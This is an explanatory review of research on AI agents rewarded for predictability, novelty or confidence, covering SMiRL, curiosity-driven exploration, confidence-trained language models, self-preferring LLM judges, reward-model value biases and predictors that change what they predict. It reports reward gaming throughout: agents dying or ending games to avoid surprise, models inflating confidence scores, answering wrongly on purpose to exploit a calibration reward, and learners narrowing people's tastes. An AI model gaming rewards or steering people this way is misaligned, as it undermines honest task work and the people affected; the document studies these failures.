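An AI could come to prefer order by being rewarded for it, and researchers can study this directly by rewarding an agent for order and watching what it does. Several groups have tried this in video games and with simulated robots, and others have rewarded agents for novelty instead. Since 2025, researchers have also rewarded language models for being confident in their own text. The agents often learn striking behaviour, but it's harder to find out whether they would continue without the reward, or when the behaviour interferes with a task.

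### A reward for the familiar

In *SMiRL* (surprise minimising reinforcement learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to avoid surprise, an idea that comes from Friston's free-energy principle. Unlike most active inference agents, these agents normally start with no preferred observations and learn what to expect from their own experience.

At the start of each episode, the agent has an almost empty record of the states it has seen. It fits a probability model to that record and takes an action. Its reward is the log probability that the model gave to the state that followed:

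r = log p(s).

The agent then adds the new state to its record and refits the model. Over many episodes, reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's behaviour to earn more of this reward.

Suppose a household robot has found a room tidy nine times in ten. Finding it tidy again gives a reward of ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11, and finding it untidy gives ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. If the room stays tidy from then on, the robot's estimated probability of finding it tidy rises towards 1, and the penalty for finding it tidy shrinks towards 0.

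The agent also receives the fitted model as an input, so it can learn how its actions will change what it later finds surprising. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that stands outside in changing weather and builds a shelter. If there are four equally common kinds of weather, every outdoor observation brings a penalty of 1.39. The first view inside the shelter is unfamiliar and brings a larger penalty. But after 20 observations outdoors and 180 indoors, the interior has a probability of 0.9 and the penalty for seeing it is only 0.11.

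This reward favours surroundings that stay the same over time, whether or not they have a short description. A robot would earn as much reward from books shelved at random as from books in alphabetical order, provided nobody moved them. In one experiment, Berseth and colleagues put pictures of chosen *Tetris* boards into the agent's record before it played. The agent then built towards a box pattern or a checkerboard, depending on the picture. So the agent's early experience, or its designer, can determine what it treats as order.

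### Tetris, fireballs and falls

In *Tetris*, the player fits falling pieces together, and each completed row disappears. Berseth and colleagues used a 40-square board and three-square pieces. The agent's model recorded how often each square had been full. If every square has been full 10% of the time, the agent gets a reward of 40 × −0.105 ≈ −4.2 for an empty board and about −10.8 for a board with one piece on it. The agent therefore has a reason to clear rows, even though it gets no separate reward for clearing them.

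After 3,000 rounds of training, the agents played almost perfectly and stopped losing. They did as well as agents penalized directly for losing. Agents that sought novelty built increasingly varied piles, and their scores got worse. These results are averages over six runs with different random seeds.

The same reward taught agents to dodge fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game *Doom*. It also reduced falls in simulated humanoid robots, across 12 random seeds. One robot began sliding towards a cliff and learned to brace itself at the edge. Another learned to stay on a pedestal while boxes flew at it. Robots rewarded for novelty jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, since they could fall in many different ways.

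The reward worked less well in a haunted house, where enemies chased the agent and the doors to a safe room changed place in every episode. With that reward alone, the agent didn't explore enough to reach the room. When the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early on but much less later.

According to an appendix, agents could avoid surprise more easily by losing. In *Doom*, they learned to die as soon as possible because a new game returned them to a familiar starting position, so the researchers had to make them invulnerable during training. In *Tetris*, agents quickly stacked the pieces in a single tower to end the game. They learned to clear rows only after the researchers made the episode continue past a loss. The near-perfect play therefore depended on the researchers noticing this shortcut and removing it.

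### Why the method needs an unstable world

An agent needs skill to avoid surprise only where the world becomes disorderly by itself. In *Tetris*, pieces keep falling whatever the player does, but in a quiet room an agent can avoid surprise by standing still, as in the dark-room problem.

Berseth and colleagues used an estimate of entropy to compare the variety of states that different agents encountered. In one of the *Doom* scenarios, the surprise-avoiding agent's entropy was 43.1 lower than a random agent's. A novelty-seeking agent's was almost the same as the random agent's, because agents already encountered about as much disorder as they could find in the game. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, avoiding surprise lowered entropy by only 2.9, whereas seeking novelty raised it by 17.2. Berseth and colleagues argue that the real world is more like the *Doom* scenario. However, they deliberately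 chose unstable environments for their main tests, so the results show what a reward for avoiding surprise can do in favourable conditions.

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared surprise-avoiding and surprise-seeking agents in two simple worlds. In a maze where nothing moved, the surprise-avoiding agent stood in place, while the surprise-seeking agent explored and found the goal. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-avoiding agent chased and caught the butterflies, because removing them left fewer possible arrangements to see. The surprise-seeking agent left them flying. The surprise-avoiding agent simplified its world by removing what it couldn't predict, even though neither agent was rewarded for catching butterflies.

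Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that decides before each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise. It tries both and increasingly picks the one with the higher score on

|H − H_random| / H_random,

where H is the entropy of the states it saw and H_random is the entropy for an agent acting at random. If the random agent's entropy is 10, seeking surprise raises it to 15 and avoiding surprise lowers it to 9, the scores are 0.5 and 0.1, so the agent will mostly seek surprise.

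Over five seeds, this agent sought surprise in the maze and avoided it in *Tetris*. In a large field with few butterflies, it avoided surprise and caught more than half of them. But when butterflies were so dense that even a random agent caught many, it switched to seeking surprise and kept away from them. So the agent doesn't consistently prefer order. It is rewarded for controlling how predictable the world is, and creating order is only one way to do that.

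The adaptive agent also did slightly better than a pure surprise-seeker in the Atari game *Freeway*, where a pure surprise-avoider scored zero. In several other games, how well it controlled entropy had little relation to how well it played.

### Steadier people

When an agent's surroundings include people, a reward for predictability gives it a reason to make them predictable. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, tested a program that sets hourly energy prices for simulated workers in an office. Each day the workers shifted some of their energy use to cheaper hours, and the program tried to minimise the total bill.

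The researchers added the SMiRL reward, multiplied by a weight α, to the program's reward for a low bill. The program observed how much energy the workers used, so it could reduce its surprise only by getting them to behave more consistently from day to day. With α at 0.12, energy use was steadier throughout training. The program also learned faster, reaching its best energy reward after about 50,000 steps instead of 110,000.

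At weights of 0.25 and above, the predictability reward conflicted with the task reward, and the program settled on worse prices than it did with no predictability reward. Arnold and colleagues suggest that too much surprise avoidance discouraged exploration. Rewarding predictability can therefore worsen performance on a task, but the program was still receiving that reward, so the result doesn't show whether it would seek predictability without it.

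In the successful version, workers also crowded their energy use into the hours just before the expensive period, a side effect that would strain the grid if many buildings did the same. The program had no incentive to prevent these peaks because its reward didn't penalize them.

Predictability can also be a property of the agent's own movements. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) wanted robots that people could anticipate. Their agents maximise

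task reward − k × entropy rate,

where the entropy rate measures how uncertain the next state is given the earlier ones, and k sets how much task reward the agent should give up for predictability. Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two rooms without fail. Its next room is always certain, so its entropy rate is zero. Under SMiRL, each room has a probability of 0.5 and costs 0.69 every time, so the robot would do better to stay in one of them. In simulated robotics and driving tasks, Jarne Ornia and colleagues obtained much more predictable agents that still earned close to the best task reward.

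### Agents that seek novelty

A common form of artificial curiosity rewards an agent for errors in its predictions. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested it in 54 environments without rewarding the agents for their scores. The agents still outscored a random player in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded what they saw.

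In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the game goes on. The agent collected points as a by-product of making new patterns. It also tried to stay alive, because dying took it back to an opening it could already predict, whereas the surprise-avoiding agents in *Doom* had sought death for that predictability.

When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's software. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers lay them out to lead players from one new thing to the next. But in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents could do worse than random play.

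Later that year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested a different bonus. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict the list. The bonus is the second network's error, which is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the agent sees similar ones. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, agents with this bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for agents without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human.

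Once these agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often started doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or slipping between laser gates. The researchers think these situations may have stayed novel because they are hard to reach and survive. Like the robot that tidies empty rooms, the agents were earning a bonus for behavior that didn't help with the task.

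### The noisy television

In the same study of *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents rewarded for failing to predict the next screen averaged only 400 points. The game sometimes repeated an agent's last action at random, so an agent standing at the boundary between two rooms couldn't predict which room it would be in next, however much it learned. It went back and forth between the rooms and kept collecting reward.

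Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after the example of the screen of static. In their earlier study, Burda and colleagues tested it in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and let the agents change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the reward reliably after much longer training.

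The newer bonus, random network distillation, doesn't completely solve the problem. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), agents using it spent two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as agents trained with a method for reaching a particular goal. They continued to do this after finding the goal. The television reduced their success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agents, so the extra time there did little additional harm.

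*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a test on a grid where each square showed 200 pixels. The pixels were predictable on half of the squares and changed at random with every visit on the rest. After 35,000 steps, an agent given one of two curiosity rewards that Schmidhuber published in 1991 had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable squares. An agent given the other reward had an error of 2.94. A model that predicts 0.5 for every random pixel has an error of about 7.07, so the first agent had learned almost nothing useful.

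In the test worlds of *CIG* (2026), an agent can generate its own noise with a single action that randomly changes the colours of the floor or walls. It could in principle earn unlimited prediction-error reward this way without exploring at all. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a reward for learning progress, similar to Schmidhuber's compression progress, but still describes reliable exploration near such distractions as an open problem.

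### Language models rewarded for confidence

When a language model writes text instead of predicting the next word of existing text, each word it chooses affects how predictable the next one is. Rewarding the model for confidence can then teach it to write more predictable text.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used a model's confidence as its only reward. The measure of confidence, self-certainty, is higher the further the model's probabilities for the next word are from being equal. With only two possible words, probabilities of 50% and 50% would score 0, 90% and 10% would score 0.51, and 99% and 1% would score 1.61. The model wrote seven answers to each mathematics problem, and training made the ones with above-average self-certainty more likely, without checking whether they were correct.

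A small model trained this way improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on a standard mathematics test. Rewarding correct answers instead brought it to 63.6%. The confidence reward also raised the model's score on a programming test from 9.3% to 15.3%, whereas training on correct answers lowered it slightly. The model often started to explain its reasoning before answering, even when the instructions asked for the reasoning elsewhere.

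These gains don't necessarily come from confidence itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) mentions a finding that some models get better at mathematics even with spurious rewards. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards made the model collapse, which counts against this explanation for their results.

When a frozen copy of the original model scored its self-certainty, the model also learned to inflate the score. After about 100 updates, it began adding an extra, already solved problem to each answer, and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scoring model changed along with the model in training.

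Even so, longer training can reduce performance. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers, and performance rose and then fell with all of them. Even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Their explanation is that such rewards amplify whatever the model already favours. Suppose the reward goes to the most common answer, which has probability p. If training fully optimised that reward, the probability would rise to

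p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. With β at 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, and after another round to 92%. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. The formula contains nothing about whether the answer is correct. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, only three of its preferred answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

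How the answers collapsed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Ten words at 90% each have a combined probability of 35%, but a hundred have less than 0.003%. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and brings the average down. Of the results in these experiments, this repetition comes closest to a language model making its surroundings orderly. But the training reinforced the repetition directly, so it doesn't show that the model had come to value repetition.

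*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found similar collapses in programming. In two runs with an entropy reward, accuracy peaked at about 15% and then fell to about 13% as the answers became much shorter. Other runs produced answers of the maximum length. A penalty for drifting from the original model turned the long answers into short ones but didn't improve the final accuracy.

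This training can also help a model with problems it wasn't trained on. He and colleagues trained a model separately on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers. In each case, the model then solved two other problems it had previously got wrong. But this kind of test measures accuracy, so we can't use it to find out whether a model rewarded for predictable text would favour order in other things.

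A badly designed confidence reward can give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and Motani (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, studied models that give an answer and state how confident they are in it. Suppose a model that states confidence c scores 1 − (1 − c)² if it is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right does best to say 70%, which scores 0.79 on average. But it can score 1 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Adding a bonus of 1 for correct answers removes this incentive, because an honest attempt then scores 1.49 on average. Tan and colleagues found that models sometimes exploited such rewards on practical datasets, and they describe how to design rewards without this flaw.

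Some researchers reward novelty to counter the collapse, much as the bonus for new places helped in the haunted house. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes EVOL RL, a method that rewards both agreement among answers and differences in their meaning. Another method, RLP, comes closer to rewarding compression. As described by He and colleagues, the model reasons before predicting the next word of an existing text and is rewarded for how much the reasoning improves the prediction. If reasoning raises the probability of the correct word from 25% to 50%, it saves one bit. The model can't increase its reward by making the text repetitive, because the text is fixed.

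### What happens when the reward stops

These experiments show that rewarding agents for predictability or novelty can make them seek it out, but none shows that this behaviour becomes a preference that outlasts the reward. In the clearest conflicts with a task, such as the office prices and the television in the maze, the agents were still being rewarded for the behaviour that interfered with the task. Tests of a confidence-trained language model on programming show that the effects of training carry over to new material, but not that they would survive further training without the reward.

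Burda and colleagues cite evidence that agents trained on curiosity alone learn a new task faster afterwards. This shows that curiosity is good preparation, but not whether the agents keep exploring when exploration no longer helps. In their own transfer experiment, agents kept receiving the curiosity reward after they moved to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

The closest thing to a test of whether a behavior outlasts its reward happened by accident in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agents rewarded only for novelty, through random network distillation, learned to interact with some of the objects. As the interactions became repetitive, the bonus for them faded, and the agents didn't keep them up consistently. This is only weak evidence against novelty-seeking becoming a terminal preference, because the agents could still earn the bonus by looking for novelty elsewhere.

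The butterfly field would allow a proper test of whether a taste for predictability is harder to remove than an ordinary learned routine. Researchers could train one agent to catch butterflies by rewarding it for avoiding surprise, and a second by rewarding it for each butterfly it catches. They could then drop those rewards and reward both agents only for reaching a marked square. Both would probably chase butterflies at first out of habit. If each detour delayed the new reward, continued training would tend to weaken the habit, and the researchers could measure how long it lasted in each agent. If it lasted longer in the first agent, that would suggest that the taste for predictability is harder to remove.

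## Whether predictive models favour what they find easy to predict

Some language models, when developers use them to judge which of two texts is better, give higher marks to text they find easy to predict. Learning to predict text doesn't itself reward a model for favouring predictable text. This bias is the closest known case of a habit of prediction turning into an evaluation. It matters more when developers use the model's judgements to train another model, or when a predictor can influence what it has to predict.

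### Perplexity

Suppose a text has two tokens, the words or word-pieces that a language model reads. The model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and, having read it, gave the second 1/8. It therefore gave the whole text a probability of 1/16. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N),

which here is (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If it had given both tokens a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would have been 2.

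Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text. A proverb has low perplexity for a model that was trained on it many times, even if its words follow no simple pattern. A preference for low perplexity would therefore be a preference for familiar text, which overlaps only partly with orderly text.

### Judges and familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first released in 2024, began with language models' tendency to favour their own answers. They used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's answer.

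The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Of the six models whose perplexity they could calculate, four favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. These four favoured lower-perplexity answers about as much whether they or another model had written them. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges may favour their own text because it is familiar rather than because they wrote it.

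If familiar answers were better, people should have favoured them as strongly as the models did, so the comparison with people helps to rule out that explanation. The researchers found the same pattern in several Llama models, but they couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour other models from their own family. They collected 9,312 judgments from four families, and no judge assessed its own answers. The family effect is a judge's average support for its own family's answers minus the other three judges' support for them. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620, where 0.5 is an even split, but the other judges gave them 0.544, so the family effect was only 0.076. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497, close to an even split, but the other judges gave them 0.421,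 so its family effect was also 0.076. The average across the four families was 0.067.

Judges gave tokens in answers from their own model family an average log probability of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other answers. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 1/2 and 1/4. In a statistical model that controlled for answer quality, length and style, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35%. When the researchers also controlled for how probable the judge found each answer, the increase fell to about 12%. In log-odds, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

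Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of the effect. In models of this kind, adding a variable can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. Another factor, such as a real quality that the judge detects, might also make same-family text both easier to predict and more likely to win. The measurements covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. The judges were also inconsistent, since swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

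Familiarity explains less in *Fairness or Fluency?* by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), which studied judges choosing between answers in different languages. Most of the judges favoured English. For the judge whose results the researchers plotted, the correlation between an answer's perplexity and the judge's preference for it was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9–16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Perplexity explained the least for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues note that errors in measuring perplexity could make it look less important than it is.

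### Separating familiarity from quality

A cleaner experiment would give judges texts that are equally good but differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to construct such pairs from short stories. When they asked a model for an improbable story, it produced melodrama that was no harder to predict than its usual work. Making its word choice more random produced less predictable stories, but some made no sense. One described a river that had not existed for centuries as both shown on a map and missing from it. The researchers then looked for natural differences in predictability among ordinary stories, but two of the four less predictable ones they read had serious breaks in logic.

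The two researchers judged the more predictable story better in six of eight pairs, without knowing which story was the more predictable. A judge that preferred the predictable stories might therefore be correctly picking the better ones, so the researchers never showed these pairs to the judges.

The main experiment followed two families of small language models through the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The models' stories became more predictable. Their surprisal per token, measured by a model from the other family, fell by 7–9% for one family and about 24–25% for the other. But when the models judged pairs of stories, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point, though the data don't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. So a model can learn to write predictably without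 learning to prefer predictable writing. When asked which text was "more creative", one trained judge even chose a scrambled version of a story's words over the original 87% of the time.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, argue more directly against the idea that judges favour what is familiar. They had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. If familiarity made judges score a selection higher, the models should have favoured their own, but they didn't once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same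 scores.

Labels did affect the scores. Judges rated a selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. Familiarity can't explain this difference, because the selections were identical. But Chae and colleagues did not measure perplexity, and a judge may find a sentence easy to predict without finding a list of story elements familiar. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence against familiarity as a general explanation of self-preference than against the effect of perplexity on judgments of text.

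Newer studies still find self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, whereas the labels in Chae and colleagues' study created a bias.

### How a reward model inherits values

A reward model is a network that scores responses, and developers use its scores as the reward when they train other language models. They usually build it from an existing language model, the base model, and train it on pairs of responses in which someone has picked the better one, to teach it what people prefer. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it also keeps some of its base model's predictions about what people would say.

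The research builds on a method that Christian and other colleagues introduced in 2025. They asked a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This ranks every one-token answer, including interesting ones that sampling might miss. The same developer had used the same preference data to build one reward model on Google's Gemma and another on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model ranked versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model ranked versions of "Freedom" highest.

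To find out whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency, which covers individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, which covers relationships ("friends", "love"). When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was of medium size. Both groups had more communion than agency words in their top 10. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

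When the question was about the worst thing, the difference between the two groups reversed, so the Llama-based models weren't just giving agency words higher scores whatever the question. The results from a second dictionary were less consistent. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the differences were in the same direction when the question was about the worst thing. Those scores may partly reflect a tendency to favour certain words in any answer, rather than a value.

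### Tracing the difference to predictions

If the base models were responsible, the same difference should appear in their predictions before anyone trains them to score responses. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 nouns as answers to the same questions. As names for the best thing, Llama gave relatively higher probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words. The difference appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the raw models, which had only learned to predict text.

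They also compared the models across the whole vocabulary. If p is the probability that Gemma gives to a token and q is the probability that Llama gives it, then log q − log p behaves like a reward. It is, up to constants, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The trouble is that tokens neither model would ever use can have enormous ratios, so the researchers weighted the difference by the average probability:

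½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 0.25 × 1.39 ≈ 0.35. A token that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion becomes a thousand times as likely, but scores only about 0.0000000035.

On this measure, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token and "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting symbol. The researchers then compared models of many sizes from the two families. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and the gap generally grew with model size. To check the method, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with words like "obedience" and "tradition", and the measure picked out the words they had added.

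### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the two small base models, using the same settings and data. Training on about 77,000 human preferences moved the Gemma-based model towards agency and the Llama-based one towards communion. The gap between them narrowed early on but stopped closing about a third of the way through training.

In runs with different amounts of data from another source, it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more to mitigate the difference, though the number depends on the models. A reward model built on Qwen leaned even more strongly towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and 100,000 preferences did not close its gap with either of the others. Some reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences still showed a large gap. Their training method is designed to preserve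 the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also have kept the base model's leanings, but nobody has tested this separately.

These results concern short answers and a few kinds of value. They do not show that a reward model gives higher scores to whatever its base model can easily predict, and the researchers did not examine words about order. The same method could be used to compare the scores of words like "symmetry" and "regularity" with those of "variety" and "surprise". Even a high score for "symmetry" might only mean that people often praised symmetry in the training text. The leanings that Christian and colleagues found most likely came from the content of the text, and a simplicity bias common to both base models would not explain why the leanings differ.

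### From a prior to a training objective

A reward model can reward one network for a preference that another network acquired without being rewarded for it. Suppose a model gives the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the second 40%, and the reward model has inherited a slight preference for the first from another model's predictions. If training on that reward multiplies the odds of the first answer by 1.65, its share rises to about 71%.

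Christian and colleagues argue that penalising changes to the trained model addresses only half the problem, because the reward has inherited biases too.

Human choices can also favour predictable text, which is consistent with people liking what they process easily. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that annotators tend to prefer responses to which base models assign higher probability, even among equally correct responses. A reward model that learned these choices perfectly would therefore still favour conventional text. More preference data reduced the differences between Gemma and Llama, but it wouldn't remove this bias.

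Training on such rewards could make a model's writing more uniform, but it would not necessarily make the model want uniformity. A judge that scores expected text higher favours some of the texts it is given, but it has no plan to produce more expected text. The judges in these experiments could only assign scores, so the experiments did not test whether they would act to simplify anything else.

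### Predictors that change what they predict

A predictor can lower its errors by predicting better or by making events easier to predict. A news site that guesses which articles people will click could learn its readers' tastes, or it could narrow those tastes until they were easy to guess. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning system would make events easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shifts are changes that a system causes in its own future inputs. An incentive to cause them is hidden if the system learns as though the incentive didn't exist.

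In one of their two very simple tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for the first is above 0.5, the second stops varying at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the first gives an error of about 1.25 for that number and none for the second, so the learner's total error is lower in the long run if it makes a worse guess for the first number.

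Ordinary gradient descent didn't produce this trick, because it adjusts each guess to reduce the error on the current number, while the trick reduces the error on the next one.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating always lowers the agent's reward by half a point now but raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it was supposed to defect, and with ordinary training it did.

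### What meta-learning changed

The results changed when the researchers added meta-learning, in which an outer process tunes the learning process itself. In the version they mainly used, many learners train in parallel. The outer process periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly alters the learning rates. A learner that happens to guess above 0.5 makes its own future easier to predict, so it makes smaller errors and is more likely to be copied. With large populations, learners often failed both tests, although the measure of performance hadn't changed. Frequent copying also made failure more common.

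A longer view of the future is only part of the explanation, because some agents failed even when the outer process evaluated only a single step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be receiving the reward from that earlier cooperation, and selection favours it. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, showed a similar effect without meta-learning. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time because it credited cooperation with rewards that came from earlier cooperation.

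They also simulated a news site whose readers became more interested in topics they were shown and used the site less if they disliked what they saw. Meta-learning made the predictions accurate sooner and readers' interests change faster and further. The audience typically ended up with only one type of reader. Learners without meta-learning also changed their audience, but among learners with more than 60% accuracy, those with meta-learning changed it more at the same accuracy.

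The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes its environment more predictable therefore leaves the benefit to the next learner placed there and gains no advantage over its rivals. Context swapping brought behaviour in the two tests close to that of ordinary learners, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

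These learners made their inputs more predictable, which the judges of text never did. But in the first test a learner is just two numbers, so it can't have foreseen anything. The outer process selected numbers that happened to have useful effects. The habit was also a means to lower error. If the link between the two random numbers were cut, ordinary training would return the wrong guess to zero.

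### Research since 2020

Krueger and colleagues studied deliberately small systems, and their result does not show how today's language models behave. Most later research on such feedback belongs to a field called performative prediction, which studies predictions that change the outcomes they are about. The field began with a paper by Perdomo and colleagues in the same year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning the patterns in a population from steering the population as ways for a model to do well in this situation. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a firm with enough influence can use its predictions to steer people towards whatever is most profitable for it.

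*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data they bring about. A news site that had narrowed its readers' tastes could count as a success if judged only by that standard.

However, influence over outcomes doesn't always favour a simpler world. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can match the outcomes they influence perfectly and still explain none of the variation among people. If people always do something with exactly the probability that a forecast gives, a forecaster who tells everyone 50% is perfectly calibrated, but each person's behaviour is as uncertain as a coin toss. A forecaster that chose its forecasts to minimise surprise would instead make everyone's behaviour certain, because a forecast of 50% gives an average surprise of 1 bit per person and a forecast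 of 100% gives none.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers how a predictor could start choosing forecasts for their effects when nobody trained it to. It might learn to search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Or developers might create it by a method other than gradient descent, as when Krueger and colleagues' outer process copied the best learners. The paper suggests making predictors compete in a zero-sum game, where each is scored on how far it beats the other. Making an event easier to predict then helps both equally, so neither gains, much as context swapping passes the benefit to a rival. This would remove a predictor's reason to simplify the world for the sake of its score, but a predictor that already valued a simple world for its own sake would still accept a lower score to get one.
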